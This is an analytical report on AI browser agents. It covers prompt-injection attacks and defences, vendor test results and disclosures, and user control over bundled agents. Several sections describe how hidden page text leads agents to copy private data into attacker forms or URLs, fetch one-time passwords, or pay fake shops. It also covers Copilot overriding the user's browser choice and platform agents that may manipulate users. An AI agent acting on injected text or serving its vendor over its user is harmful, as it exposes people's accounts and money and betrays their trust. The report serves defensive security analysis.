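A few large browsers with independent code would therefore probably be safer than either one dominant browser or a dozen small ones. Each could pay for serious defences and put pressure on websites, and each would have something to lose. Jo's model leads to the same conclusion, but only if users can judge security. Sharing code complicates this, because it gives small vendors good defences cheaply but exposes every browser that uses it to the same flaws.

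For an agent in Chrome, the conditions for safety are mixed. Google can spread the cost of research on prompt injection over a huge number of users, and a well-publicised theft would damage a product that many people don't yet trust. But successful attacks can go unnoticed, and an agent that often stops to ask for confirmation is safer but more annoying to use, so a vendor trying to win users quickly has reason to remove some of those stops. Rules that made vendors report successful attacks, or pay part of the losses, would put the most pressure on the vendor with the most users, which can also best afford better defences.

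## How are browser agents defended, and do the vendors differ?

Vendors defend browser agents by training models to ignore hostile instructions on web pages and by limiting what an agent can do when that training fails. Google has described its limits in the most detail, and Anthropic has published the most test results, so the two are hard to rank. In independent tests, an agent's exposure to attack depended more on how much it could read and do than on whether it came with the browser. But only a browser's maker can build in some of the strongest limits, which puts extensions at a disadvantage.

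### How a browser keeps websites apart

People often have their bank, email and an unfamiliar website open at once. The same-origin policy stops the unfamiliar site from reading the other two. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so two pages of an online shop normally share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page do not. When a script on one page asks for data that belongs to another, the browser refuses unless the two origins match.

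The same-origin policy restricts scripts. A user can still copy an address from an email into an order form, which moves data between origins, and the browser allows it because a person decided to do it. An agent can do the same thing with the user's logged-in accounts, but the decision may come from text that a stranger wrote. The policy doesn't cover this because the agent isn't a script on either page.

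Browser agents can leak private data even without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, put a page of private information inside a frame, a window in a web page that displays content from another site. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the outer page and write the summary in a text box there. It copied the private data into the box every time, with all three models they tried. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other, again without an attack.

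Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, built an attack of this kind against OpenAI's Atlas. The user opened a malicious page and asked for a summary. Text on the page led the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site in the summary and enter the result in a form that went to the attacker. The attack works only if the other site can be shown in a frame and has lenient cookie settings. But in a browser like this, the protection the same-origin policy provides depends on how well the agent resists injected instructions.

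### Why models obey text on a page

A language model receives the user's request and the page's content together. The vendor can mark which is which, but the model has only learned to treat them differently, and its design doesn't force it to. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the page that resembles a legitimate instruction.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) contrasts this with how a browser handles a page. There, an element's type and origin determine what it can do, so a heading can't send a message, whatever its wording. An agent that reads the heading can send one, and if the heading's wording leads it to, the agent uses the user's authority for someone who lacks that authority. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

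Attackers can reach an agent through their own website, a review or comment on a site the user trusts, or an advert. The owner of a trusted site can't check everything that others put on it. Iqbal cites measurements showing that 92% of web pages include content from outside companies, and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes content from 66 such companies.

Injected text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. For example, a false claim in a product review could lead an agent to buy the wrong thing. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this data injection. It is harder to detect than an injected instruction because the text may look like any other review.

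Google (2026) has already found enough injections on live websites to sort them into categories. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to rank higher in search results, attempts to keep agents away, or attempts to steal or destroy data.

### An attack on Chrome, layer by layer

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out Google's design on 8 December 2025, seven weeks before auto browse launched. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a review on the shop's page contains an instruction to open the user's email and forward a message.

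In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for injected instructions while the main model plans its next step. If the classifier finds text that seems designed to manipulate the agent, Chrome blocks actions based on that text. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors, though not Google's, on hundreds of contaminated and clean pages. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages on any type of site, but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe, which Perplexity helped to develop, missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages. Vendors can't just make their detectors as sensitive as possible, because an agent that stopped at every false alarm would be tiresome to use.

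If the classifier misses the review, the main model reads it. Google has trained this model on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make it give the user's instructions priority over anything on the page. Parker still treats the model as vulnerable because it has to read untrusted text.

The model then proposes to open the user's email. Before Chrome does so, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so text in the product review can't reach it directly. Opening the user's email doesn't help them buy a T-shirt, so the critic should veto the action. The main model can then revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

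The critic is much less useful if the review only persuades the agent to choose a worse T-shirt. Adding a T-shirt to the cart is what the user asked for, and the critic can't see why the agent picked that one. The email attack would also be harder to recognise if the user's task involved email.

Chrome's next layer restricts the agent by origin. For each task, a gating function approves a read-only set of sites and a read-writable set, where the agent can also click and type. If the user wants the ingredients of a recipe delivered, the recipe site should be read-only and the grocer read-writable. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from unapproved origins, which would include the user's email during a search for a T-shirt.

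Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker answers that the gating function is never exposed to untrusted web content. But the main model, which proposes the sites, is exposed to it, so an attacker may still be able to influence the proposals. The sets also can't stop an attack that stays within one site. On a forum with private messages and public comments, for example, an agent with permission to write could post a private message as a public comment.

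Chrome also checks the web addresses that the model writes, using a fixed rule that allows the model to open only known, public addresses. Opening an address sends it to the site's server, so an attacker could otherwise leak private data by getting the agent to put it in the address.

The last layer of defence is the user. Besides the confirmations for purchases and logins, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank or medical service. Chrome never exposes stored passwords to the model. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a payment or a message. It may fail to do so, because the software first has to recognise that a click will pay or send something, and it can misread an unusual checkout page.

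Google tests these defences with automated red-teaming, which means attacking its own product. Security researchers write attacks, language models produce variations, and the system puts them on malicious test sites. Google prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as theft of money or passwords. It also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

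### What Google has shipped

Chrome didn't launch with the full design. Parker wrote that the first version of the origin limits tracked only the read-writable set. So either the agent could type on every site it was allowed to read, or Chrome didn't restrict reading at all, but Parker didn't specify which.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in late January and early February 2026, around the time auto browse came out. When they asked it about a page, it also read the page's frames from other sites. A read-only set is meant to narrow this kind of access, though reading the frames wasn't necessarily a fault, since the user may want the whole page summarised.

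In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was adjusting the layers in response to real use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) told business customers that the critic, the limit to relevant sites and the stops before important actions protected auto browse. Chrome's history now also labels pages that the agent opened in the background. Berschadski did not mention separate sets of sites for reading and writing, so Google may still not have finished that part.

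Even the full design would have a gap, because hiding unrelated frames doesn't hide third-party content written directly into a site's own page from the agent. Outside companies often supply scripts that write content this way, and Chrome treats it as the site's. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers' standard method wrongly attributes 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

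### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic relies more on the model. In August 2026 it made its extension available on all paid plans, after a pilot of about a year. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three defences. The company trains Claude on a growing library of attacks. Probes scan the content of a page as Claude receives it and warn Claude about likely injections. A classifier then checks each action against the user's request and blocks any that don't match.

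The classifier also replaced a human check. Claude used to ask for approval before each action. By default, it now proceeds if the classifier labels the action safe, but users can turn approvals back on. People who have to approve every click probably stop reading the prompts, so the change may reduce security only slightly. But users now depend on the classifier to catch mistakes they might have noticed themselves.

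Anthropic's results improved a great deal in a year. During the pilot, new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original browser-use test succeeded against its newest models, even without the probes and the classifier, so the company replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

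The table below gives the main published figures. The last two rows come from experiments by Wang and colleagues. In each test, the user had the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then do a routine task on a second site where an attacker had planted text. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the exact private data appeared on the second site. They ran Comet and Atlas three times for each of 50 pairs of site types, and the table shows the totals across those runs.

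| Agent | Attacks | Success rate with fewer safeguards | Success rate with the safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude extension, 2025 pilot | Early internal test | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same as for Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same as for Opus 4.5 | – | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Combinations of known techniques | – | Below 0.08% |
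| Comet, with three different models | Text planted on a second site | – | 61–67% |
| Atlas | Same as for Comet | – | 66% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 are comparable because Anthropic used the same attacks. In those tests, the probes available in November 2025 did little to protect Opus 4.5. Opus 5 was far more resistant before any safeguards, and the newer probes and classifier stopped the remaining attacks. The figure of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from an Anthropic support page, comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is safer than Fable 5.

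Comet and Atlas did about equally badly. With 150 runs for each model, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. When the second site was an online form that the attacker controlled, both browsers leaked the data in at least 28 of every 30 runs.

Anthropic's 0% isn't comparable to the 66% for Atlas. Wang and colleagues used different attacks and a different definition of success, and they didn't test Claude's extension. Anthropic also counts only attacks that reached the model. Comet leaked data in 61% of runs even when it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which shows that a well-known model doesn't make a browser safe, although this was an older model without the extension's safeguards.

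A rate of 0% doesn't prove safety either. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, and even 300 attempts with no successes would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attack has a 0.3% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 independent ones has a 26% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. If each has a 3.8% chance, that rises to 98%. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

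Google measures success rates too. Parker wrote that they guide every change to Chrome's defences, but neither Parker's post nor Berschadski's includes a figure.

### Brave's discovery in Comet

Brave makes a browser with its own assistant, Leo, and competes with Perplexity. In 2025 its security team tested Perplexity's Comet by hiding instructions in parts of a page that people can't see. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions into the user's other accounts and could fetch a one-time password from their email (Vardanyan, 2025, *Building Browser Agents*). Brave concluded that such an agent makes the same-origin policy "effectively useless".

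Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity in July 2025 and published it on 20 August. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publication Brave found that a later fix had not fully stopped this type of attack either, so it reported the problem again. Brave had a commercial interest in making Comet look unsafe, but it gave Perplexity several weeks to respond, and other researchers soon found related problems. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and paid without asking. This was an ordinary scam, which could fool even an agent that never obeys hidden instructions.

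Perplexity later published research on defences against prompt injection. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what companies disclose about their agents, found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing, and no documented way to contain the agent if those defences failed. Comet also had the highest level of autonomy in the survey, because it continued without approval once a user had started it. ChatGPT's agent, by contrast, asked for approval before sensitive operations.

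Vendors respond very differently to outside researchers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven companies whose products they had tested and received thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates data theft from agentic browsers. The affected vendors, which the paper does not name, declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on when to publish.

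OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It had also limited what the agent could do in Atlas.

### Defences that assume the model will fail

If models can't be made fully reliable, software outside the model has to contain the damage. Researchers published several such systems in 2026. One of them, Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent summarises data from a bank's site, the summary keeps the bank's label. Before the agent types anything on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it checks with the user first.

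SOPGuard stopped every leak in Wang and colleagues' tests. It slowed tasks by 2% to 6% and did not reduce the number completed by a statistically detectable amount. However, the agent they modified was not very capable to begin with, scoring below 50% on two of the four sets of tasks. SOPGuard also relies on the agent's own model to work out which earlier data went into a summary. The model did this accurately in tests, but a defence against a deceived model shouldn't depend too much on that model's judgment.

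Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong thing to track, because many legitimate tasks move data between sites and many attacks stay within one site. Their system, SPIDES, labels each part of a page by whether its source is trustworthy and which sites may receive it. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

For example, a shop page might show a price, a customer's review and the last digits of a saved card. The shop labels the review as untrusted and the card details as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees the price but gets placeholders for the review and the card details. It can use a second model, which can't take actions, to read the review and put a summary in another placeholder. If the agent has to read the review itself, SPIDES treats everything it does afterwards as possibly influenced by the reviewer.

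SPIDES then applies two rules. The first is that no untrusted text may have influenced an action. The second is that data may go only to a site o that satisfies

o ∈ R(context) ∩ R(data)

R(context) is the set of sites that may receive everything the agent has read so far, and R(data) is the set that may receive the hidden values it is about to send. R(context) shrinks each time the agent reads something restricted. Clicks and submissions on a site where the user may have an account must satisfy the first rule. Typing into a form without submitting it, and any action on an untrusted site, must satisfy at least one of the two rules. If an action fails its check, SPIDES prompts the user.

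To test this, Zverev and colleagues built 28 connected websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. As a worst case, they let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard. SOPGuard had a perfect score in its own test, but that test covered only leaks between sites. The new test included attacks within one site and harmful actions that moved no data.

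SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With three of the five models, agents with either no defence or SOPGuard completed the most tasks. SPIDES did best with the other two, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages that would have made a model's built-in safety filter refuse the task. It asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, against 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that users always recognise a dangerous request, but real people don't always do so.

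The greatest obstacle to using SPIDES is that websites would have to add the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to providing accessibility information for screen readers, which many sites already do. Iqbal is more pessimistic, because websites have been slow to adopt even established security features, and their owners don't know everything that outside scripts add to their pages. Wrong labels can also let attacks through. In a test of UCM, a related defence that hides untrusted text, one wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

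Iqbal's own system, INTACT, works without help from websites. It records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time. Text in an advert can therefore affect what the agent does with the advert, but not what it does with the checkout button. INTACT also rejects any action the element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on third-party content.

| Defence | Result against attacks | Cost |
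|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | No leaks between sites in its own test; 53–73% success in the broader SPIDES test | 2–6% slower; no detectable loss of completed tasks |
| SPIDES | No successful attacks | 14–33% of tasks not completed, some of which an undefended agent also fails; websites must add labels |
| INTACT | 12.8% got past the planning stage, against 73.1% for a conventional agent | 3.7% of tasks disrupted; slower |

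The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Iqbal ran this test on 1,091 real pages with their usual adverts and third-party scripts, which makes it more realistic than the other two. But INTACT doesn't deal with attacks that span several pages, and many of the attacks on Comet and Atlas were of that kind.

All three systems sometimes ask the user to decide, which replaces some of the risk that the model will be deceived with a risk that the user will carelessly approve something harmful. They are still a better basis for security than detection alone, because an attacker has to get past a rule as well as a model. Chrome's origin sets use the same principle in a simpler form.

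### Bundled agents, stand-alone browsers and extensions

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests are the best available comparison of the three product types, but they date from early 2026 and measured access rather than successful attacks.

| Agent | Type | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Bundled | Yes | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | Bundled | No | Yes |
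| Firefox AI Mode | Bundled | No | No |
| Brave Leo | Bundled | No | With permission |
| Atlas in agent mode | Stand-alone | Yes | No |
| Comet | Stand-alone | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Extension | Yes | With permission |

The four agents that read frames from other sites included at least one of each type and were also the most capable. Edge, Firefox and Brave had stronger security largely because their agents could do less. Firefox's assistant, for example, received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise it, and could not click on anything. Microsoft had funded some of the researchers' work, but Edge did not perform best in every respect, since its Copilot was the only assistant that freely read tabs from several sites.

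Bundling alone therefore didn't make an agent safer. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned particularly against Claude for Chrome, because an extension can insert its own code into web pages. Extensions also have to communicate safely with their maker's website. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a weakness that let code on one of Anthropic's web addresses send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The security firm Koi reported it on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 15 January.

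Bundled agents are open to some of the same attacks. Ofonagoro (September 2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's.

A browser maker can still enforce limits that an extension maker can't. It controls the program that loads every page, so it can keep a frame from reaching any part of the agent and stop a request before it leaves the computer. It can also keep passwords where the model can't access them. It could even record which script wrote each part of a page. INTACT does this from inside the page, so Iqbal had to assume that the page's own scripts would not interfere. That assumption would be unnecessary if the browser did the recording.

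Anthropic can train its model, block dangerous sites and check each action. Those measures may make its Chrome extension safer in practice than a browser that separates sites better but uses a weaker model. But Anthropic can't change how Chrome separates one site from another.

Google shares this advantage with much smaller companies. Perplexity controls Comet's code and could build origin sets or something like SOPGuard into it. Comet already gets site isolation from Chromium, but the critic and site gating are part of Google's agent. Perplexity would have to develop its own versions, with far fewer users to spread the cost over.

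## How much control do users keep when the agent comes with the browser?

People who get an agent with their browser can usually switch it off, but they can't make a rival the built-in agent. They can limit what it sees and rely on it to ask before important steps, although frequent requests may make them careless. They have the least control over switching to another agent, because the new one starts without much of the information the old one had collected. Their control also depends on where they live, since Microsoft gives Windows users in Europe choices that Americans don't get.

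### Switching the agent off

Channel Insider's *Gemini AI Brings Chrome Into the AI Era* reports that Google described Gemini as opt-in when it added the assistant to Chrome in September 2025. Users had to activate it and could pause it at any time, and it was unavailable in Incognito mode. Auto browse also requires a paid plan, and in May 2026 Google's *Help right where you need it* listed it as available to subscribers in the United States and India.

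Stopping Gemini from acting on pages takes five clicks. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to open Chrome's menu, then Settings, "AI innovations" and "Gemini in Chrome", and turn off "Let Gemini browse for you". Turning off everything on that settings page also hides the Gemini button and stops Gemini from reading pages. But users can't uninstall Gemini, because it is part of Chrome, according to Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off Gemini in Chrome (Side Panel and Page Sharing)* (2026).

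That limit matters less than it may seem. In the Microsoft case, Judge Jackson reasoned that code gives users nothing unless the computer runs it, so a switch that stays off is nearly as good as an uninstall button. Five clicks aren't much of an obstacle either. In the experiment with Google and Bing, the effort of changing a setting hardly mattered, but many people never thought about the setting. The initial setting therefore probably affects more people than the number of clicks needed to change it.

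Mozilla lets people turn off Firefox's AI features, according to PC Gamer's *Mozilla says Microsoft goes too far with Copilot*. Firefox and Brave users also have less to turn off, because both browsers' assistants could do less than Gemini when researchers tested them in early 2026. ChatGPT and Claude are available in Chrome as extensions, so users must add them and can remove them by removing the extension.

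Microsoft has been the most forceful. It preinstalls Copilot on most versions of Windows 11. Mozilla has complained, PC Gamer reports, that Microsoft also installed the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically and added a hard-to-reassign Copilot key to keyboards. Microsoft says it plans to roll back some AI features.

Replacing a bundled agent is harder than turning it off. Someone who prefers ChatGPT can add its extension to Chrome and unpin Gemini. But the permissions in Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* cover location, the microphone, sharing the current tab and browsing for the user, and none of them lets another company's agent take Gemini's place, so ChatGPT still has only the powers of an extension. A browser maker could offer more choice than this. In Europe, Microsoft lets other companies provide web search through the search box on the Windows taskbar, according to Computer Weekly's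 *Study reveals Microsoft tactics to lure Windows users*.

### Does Windows respect a choice once the user has made it?

Brignull and Bowles (2026), in *Over The Edge 2.0*, tested whether Microsoft lets people install another browser, make it the default and keep it. Harry Brignull has studied manipulative interfaces since 2010, and Cennydd Bowles is a technology ethicist. They set up eight virtual PCs, four with Windows 10 Home and four with Windows 11 Home, across the United States, India, the UK and Germany, each with a local internet address. Germany represented the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They then went through the steps an ordinary user would take and checked the screens against a list of sixteen manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading wording.

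They concluded that Microsoft interferes at all three stages in all four regions. But a single bad screen was enough for that verdict, so it hides large differences:

| What the researchers tested | US and India | UK | EEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's two switches for using Edge data | On | Off | Off |
| Permission to personalise adverts in Edge | Pre-ticked | User must choose | User must choose |
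| Microsoft's advert on Google's page for downloading Chrome | Shown | Shown | Absent |
| Results opened from Windows Search | Edge | Edge | User's browser |
| Links in Copilot's answers | Pane inside Copilot | Pane inside Copilot | Pane inside Copilot |
| Default browser after moving to Windows 11 from a backup | Edge | Edge | Edge |

For the backup test, Brignull and Bowles made Vivaldi, a small browser, the default on a Windows 10 PC. They then backed up the PC with Microsoft's tool and restored it on Windows 11, where Edge was now the default. Windows Search listed Vivaldi with an "Open" button, but the button led to the Microsoft Store, where they had to install Vivaldi again. Many people are moving to Windows 11 because Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025.

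The Copilot result is the most relevant to agents. Clicking a link in one of its answers opened the page inside the Copilot app, probably using Edge, whatever browser the user had chosen. The researchers accept that Copilot may give better help if it can read the page, but they think Microsoft should ask first. That seems right, because a person who only wants to read the page loses their own browser's extensions and saved logins without any benefit.

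Brignull and Bowles attribute the regional differences to regulation or the threat of it. Mozilla's *Over The Edge 2.0*, a blog post announcing the report, credits the Digital Markets Act. The UK results suggest that the Act is only part of the explanation. It doesn't apply there, yet Microsoft's British version mostly matched the European one on requests for personal data, while mostly matching the American one on respect for the default browser. The UK kept the EU's main privacy rules after leaving, so privacy law probably explains the data switches and the Digital Markets Act explains most of the rest.

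The study doesn't show how many people these designs win for Edge. The researchers didn't observe users, and inferred the effects from their own experience and earlier research. They suspect that the designs helped Edge's share of web use on Windows rise by 3.9 percentage points worldwide between early 2024 and early 2026. But the share rose by 6.6 points in Germany, where Microsoft had removed many of the designs, and by only 4.3 in the United States. These figures don't support the idea that the designs were the main cause, although countries differ in other ways and Microsoft made some of the European changes partway through the period.

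Microsoft told TechFinitive that it had nothing to add, according to *Experts in “deceptive design” say Microsoft still using coercive tactics*. Mozilla also raised the findings with Microsoft directly. In *100 Days Later* (2026), published on 7 October, Mozilla reported that the main problems remained. It asked Microsoft to give everyone the European version of Windows, fix that version's remaining problems, and stop pinning Edge to the taskbar without asking. Mozilla is now taking the findings to regulators. Mozilla lawyer Kush Amlani expects that only government action will work, according to Slashdot's *Mozilla is Calling Out Microsoft for Forcing Edge on Users* (2026).

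Mozilla commissioned the study, and its own browser lost 1.7 points on Windows over the same two years. In November it advertised in the streets around Microsoft's annual conference and opened a "complaints line", according to Mozilla's *Is Microsoft undermining your browser choice?* (2026). The researchers say Mozilla had no influence on their findings, and they put their screenshots online for anyone to check. Mozilla's interest is a bigger problem for the choice of company to study than for the findings, because the study covers only Microsoft and can't show whether Google or Apple treats people better. Amlani told TechFinitive that Microsoft is not alone in using such tactics.

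### What the agent sees and remembers

In Chrome, "Share current tab by default" and "Let Gemini browse for you" are separate settings, so a user can let Gemini read pages without letting it act on them. Gemini needs separate permission to sign in to each site. Google says its password manager lists the sites where Gemini may sign in, and the user can remove any site from the list.

An agent's memory is harder for users to oversee than its access. According to EMARKETER's *Google Chrome’s AI upgrade puts Gemini in front of billions of users*, Chrome's vice president of product, Mike Torres, said in 2025 that Gemini would remember people's browsing history and connect to services such as YouTube and Google Calendar. Users can check a list of permitted sites for mistakes, but it is harder to read through months of browsing history and work out what an agent may have concluded from it.

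OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026) describes some finer controls in Atlas, the company's closed browser. Its browser memories were off until the user turned them on. A switch in the address bar let users stop ChatGPT from reading a site or forming memories from it. This was a good place for the switch, since people are more likely to think about privacy when they open their bank's website than when they look through a settings menu. Atlas also kept its agent from reading or writing ChatGPT's memories, which limited what a malicious page could steal or plant.

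OpenAI didn't train its models on the pages people browsed in Atlas unless they opted in. But some users may not have expected that if they had already allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered their conversations in Atlas, including any website content they attached.

Brignull and Bowles describe a similar problem in Windows, where several small permissions may add up to a large one. During Windows 11 setup, Microsoft offers to bring over data from other browsers. If the user agrees, Edge imports history, bookmarks and passwords from Chrome every time it starts. Edge then offers to synchronise its data across the user's devices, which sends it through Microsoft's servers. On a third screen, about making Microsoft's products "more useful", Microsoft asks to use browsing data for personalised adverts. Someone who accepts all three may have let Microsoft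 build an advertising profile partly from what they did in Chrome.

The researchers didn't trace the data, so they don't know whether Microsoft uses it this way, and they asked the company to clarify. They did find that the import is hard to stop. The setup screen directs people who change their minds to an internal Edge address that they can't click or copy.

Businesses get more precise controls than individuals. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a page for administrators, lists policies that allow or block auto browse on particular sites. For individuals, Google describes one switch that turns the agent's browsing on or off altogether. The administrator's controls would better suit someone who wants an agent to help with groceries but never to visit their pension provider's site.

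### Approval fatigue

Agents ask for approval at different points. Claude's extension at first asked before each action, and Chrome's auto browse is meant to stop at important steps. Google says Gemini Spark, another of its agents that can browse for the user, asks for confirmation before every web task.

Asking users for approval more often can make them less safe because of approval fatigue, the tendency to read each request less carefully as the number of requests grows. A user who has approved thirty harmless clicks may approve the next one out of habit, even if it sends their money to a stranger.

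Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent needs 40 clicks to finish a task and a hidden instruction on a page causes one of them. If the agent asks for approval before every click, the user could stop any attack, but reads only one request in ten and so catches 10% of attacks. If the agent asks only before payments, messages and logins, the user has no chance to stop the 30% of attacks that involve none of these. But the user sees two requests instead of 40 and reads eight in ten, so they catch 56% of attacks (0.7 × 0.8). Asking before every click would be safer only if the user read more than 56% of those requests.

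Spark users confirm a task before the agent starts browsing. They can reject a task they didn't want, but this confirmation can't stop the agent from following an instruction it finds on a page ten minutes later.

No published study seems to measure how users' attention falls as a browser agent asks more questions. The nearest evidence comes from cookie banners. Brignull and Bowles cite an experiment by Chile's consumer protection agency in which changing the preset option cut the share of people who rejected cookies from 67.2% to 5.5%. The experiment measured the effect of a preset answer rather than fatigue, and accepting cookies matters much less than approving a payment. Still, it suggests that many people answer an interruption in whatever way ends it soonest. An agent whose easiest button is "Allow" will probably get many approvals that users gave little thought to.

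Some of the stronger defences would make this worse. In its tests, SPIDES asked for approval about 1.8 times per task, so a person who delegated ten tasks a day would face about 18 requests daily.

Rules that the user sets once avoid much of the problem. A spending limit of $100, or a list of sites the agent may never open, works just as well when the user is tired. The remaining requests can then be rare and specific, clearly showing the amount and the recipient.

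### Whose side is the agent on?

These settings limit an agent, but they don't determine whose interests it serves. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that agents from the big technology companies will serve those companies first, and that people need agents loyal only to the user.

They start from what intermediaries do. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two. An intermediary may work for its clients' benefit or its own, and it may simply pass messages on or decide what the two sides can do. On this scheme, Amazon, Google and Meta are self-interested go-betweens that also set the terms. The three researchers expect a "platform agent", one that such a company controls, to inherit this role and strengthen it in four ways:

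- It knows each person closely, through their conversations and errands, where today's advertising relies mostly on statistical guesses. That makes manipulation easier.
- It does the comparing that people used to do themselves, so they are less likely to notice when it favours the company's own products or those of advertisers.
- It chooses what people read, and can summarise it in a way that changes their opinions.
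- It can refuse to do things that break the company's rules, even where those rules are unreasonable.

They think this is the likely outcome unless somebody intervenes. The platforms already have the users and the records of how people work online that they need to train agents, and they need a return on billions of dollars of investment. Newer companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves, so replacing the incumbents wouldn't solve the problem.

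Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative called an "agent advocate", which runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and has no obligations to a platform. It could combine several social media feeds, block tracking, or read an article and decide whether it is worth buying. They think this would require public funding for capable AI models and computing power, open standards that let agents work together, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out independent agents.

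The argument about incentives is persuasive, but in 2025 it was mostly a prediction. Copilot's handling of links is a small piece of evidence for it, since the assistant disregards the user's choice in a way that benefits another Microsoft product. An agent booking a worse hotel because the hotel had paid would be much more serious, and users would find that very hard to detect. How the company behind an agent earns its money probably matters more than whether it owns a browser. An independent agent funded by commissions could act less in users' interests than a bundled one funded by subscriptions.

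Kapoor and colleagues admit that a company selling agent advocates would also have a profit motive and might change course later. No one yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent stays loyal, either. But the researchers go too far in calling their proposal a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The platforms would lose money, and some users could be worse off if an independent agent were clumsier or less secure. Kapoor was affiliated with both Mozilla and Princeton University at the time, so the paper isn't entirely separate from Mozilla's campaign for independent browsers.

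### The case for an integrated agent

A bundled agent is simpler because it needs no installation and its permissions are in the same menu as the browser's other settings. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect platform agents to be more convenient, because the big companies have more data, computing power and engineers, and established security teams. For someone who finds computers difficult, that convenience may matter more than a wider choice. An agent advocate could also do a lot of damage if its owner set it up badly.

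An agent that comes with the browser may also be cheaper, since a company that earns money elsewhere can give it away. Chrome users mostly don't see that saving yet, because auto browse comes with a subscription.

The third advantage is accountability. If Gemini pays the wrong shop, Google can't blame another supplier, because it made the browser, the model and the password manager. If a Chrome extension makes the same mistake, its maker and Google could blame each other. Independent agents would make responsibility even harder to trace. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that link each agent to a person or company, and clearing houses that would check transactions between agents and handle complaints. Neither exists on the scale they have in mind.

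However, the one company that users can complain to doesn't necessarily cover their losses. In April 2026 Google told users of auto browse that they were responsible for what Gemini did during a task. The accountability argument would be much stronger if vendors of bundled agents accepted part of the liability.

### Leaving with one's data

Users who dislike all this can leave, but leaving gets harder as the agent gathers more information about them. After several years, an agent may have inferred which airline a user avoids and how they like to write to their landlord. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this tacit knowledge will improve the service so much that people will find it harder to leave an agent than a website. They note that ChatGPT can already refer to all of a person's past conversations and that Gemini can draw on their search history.

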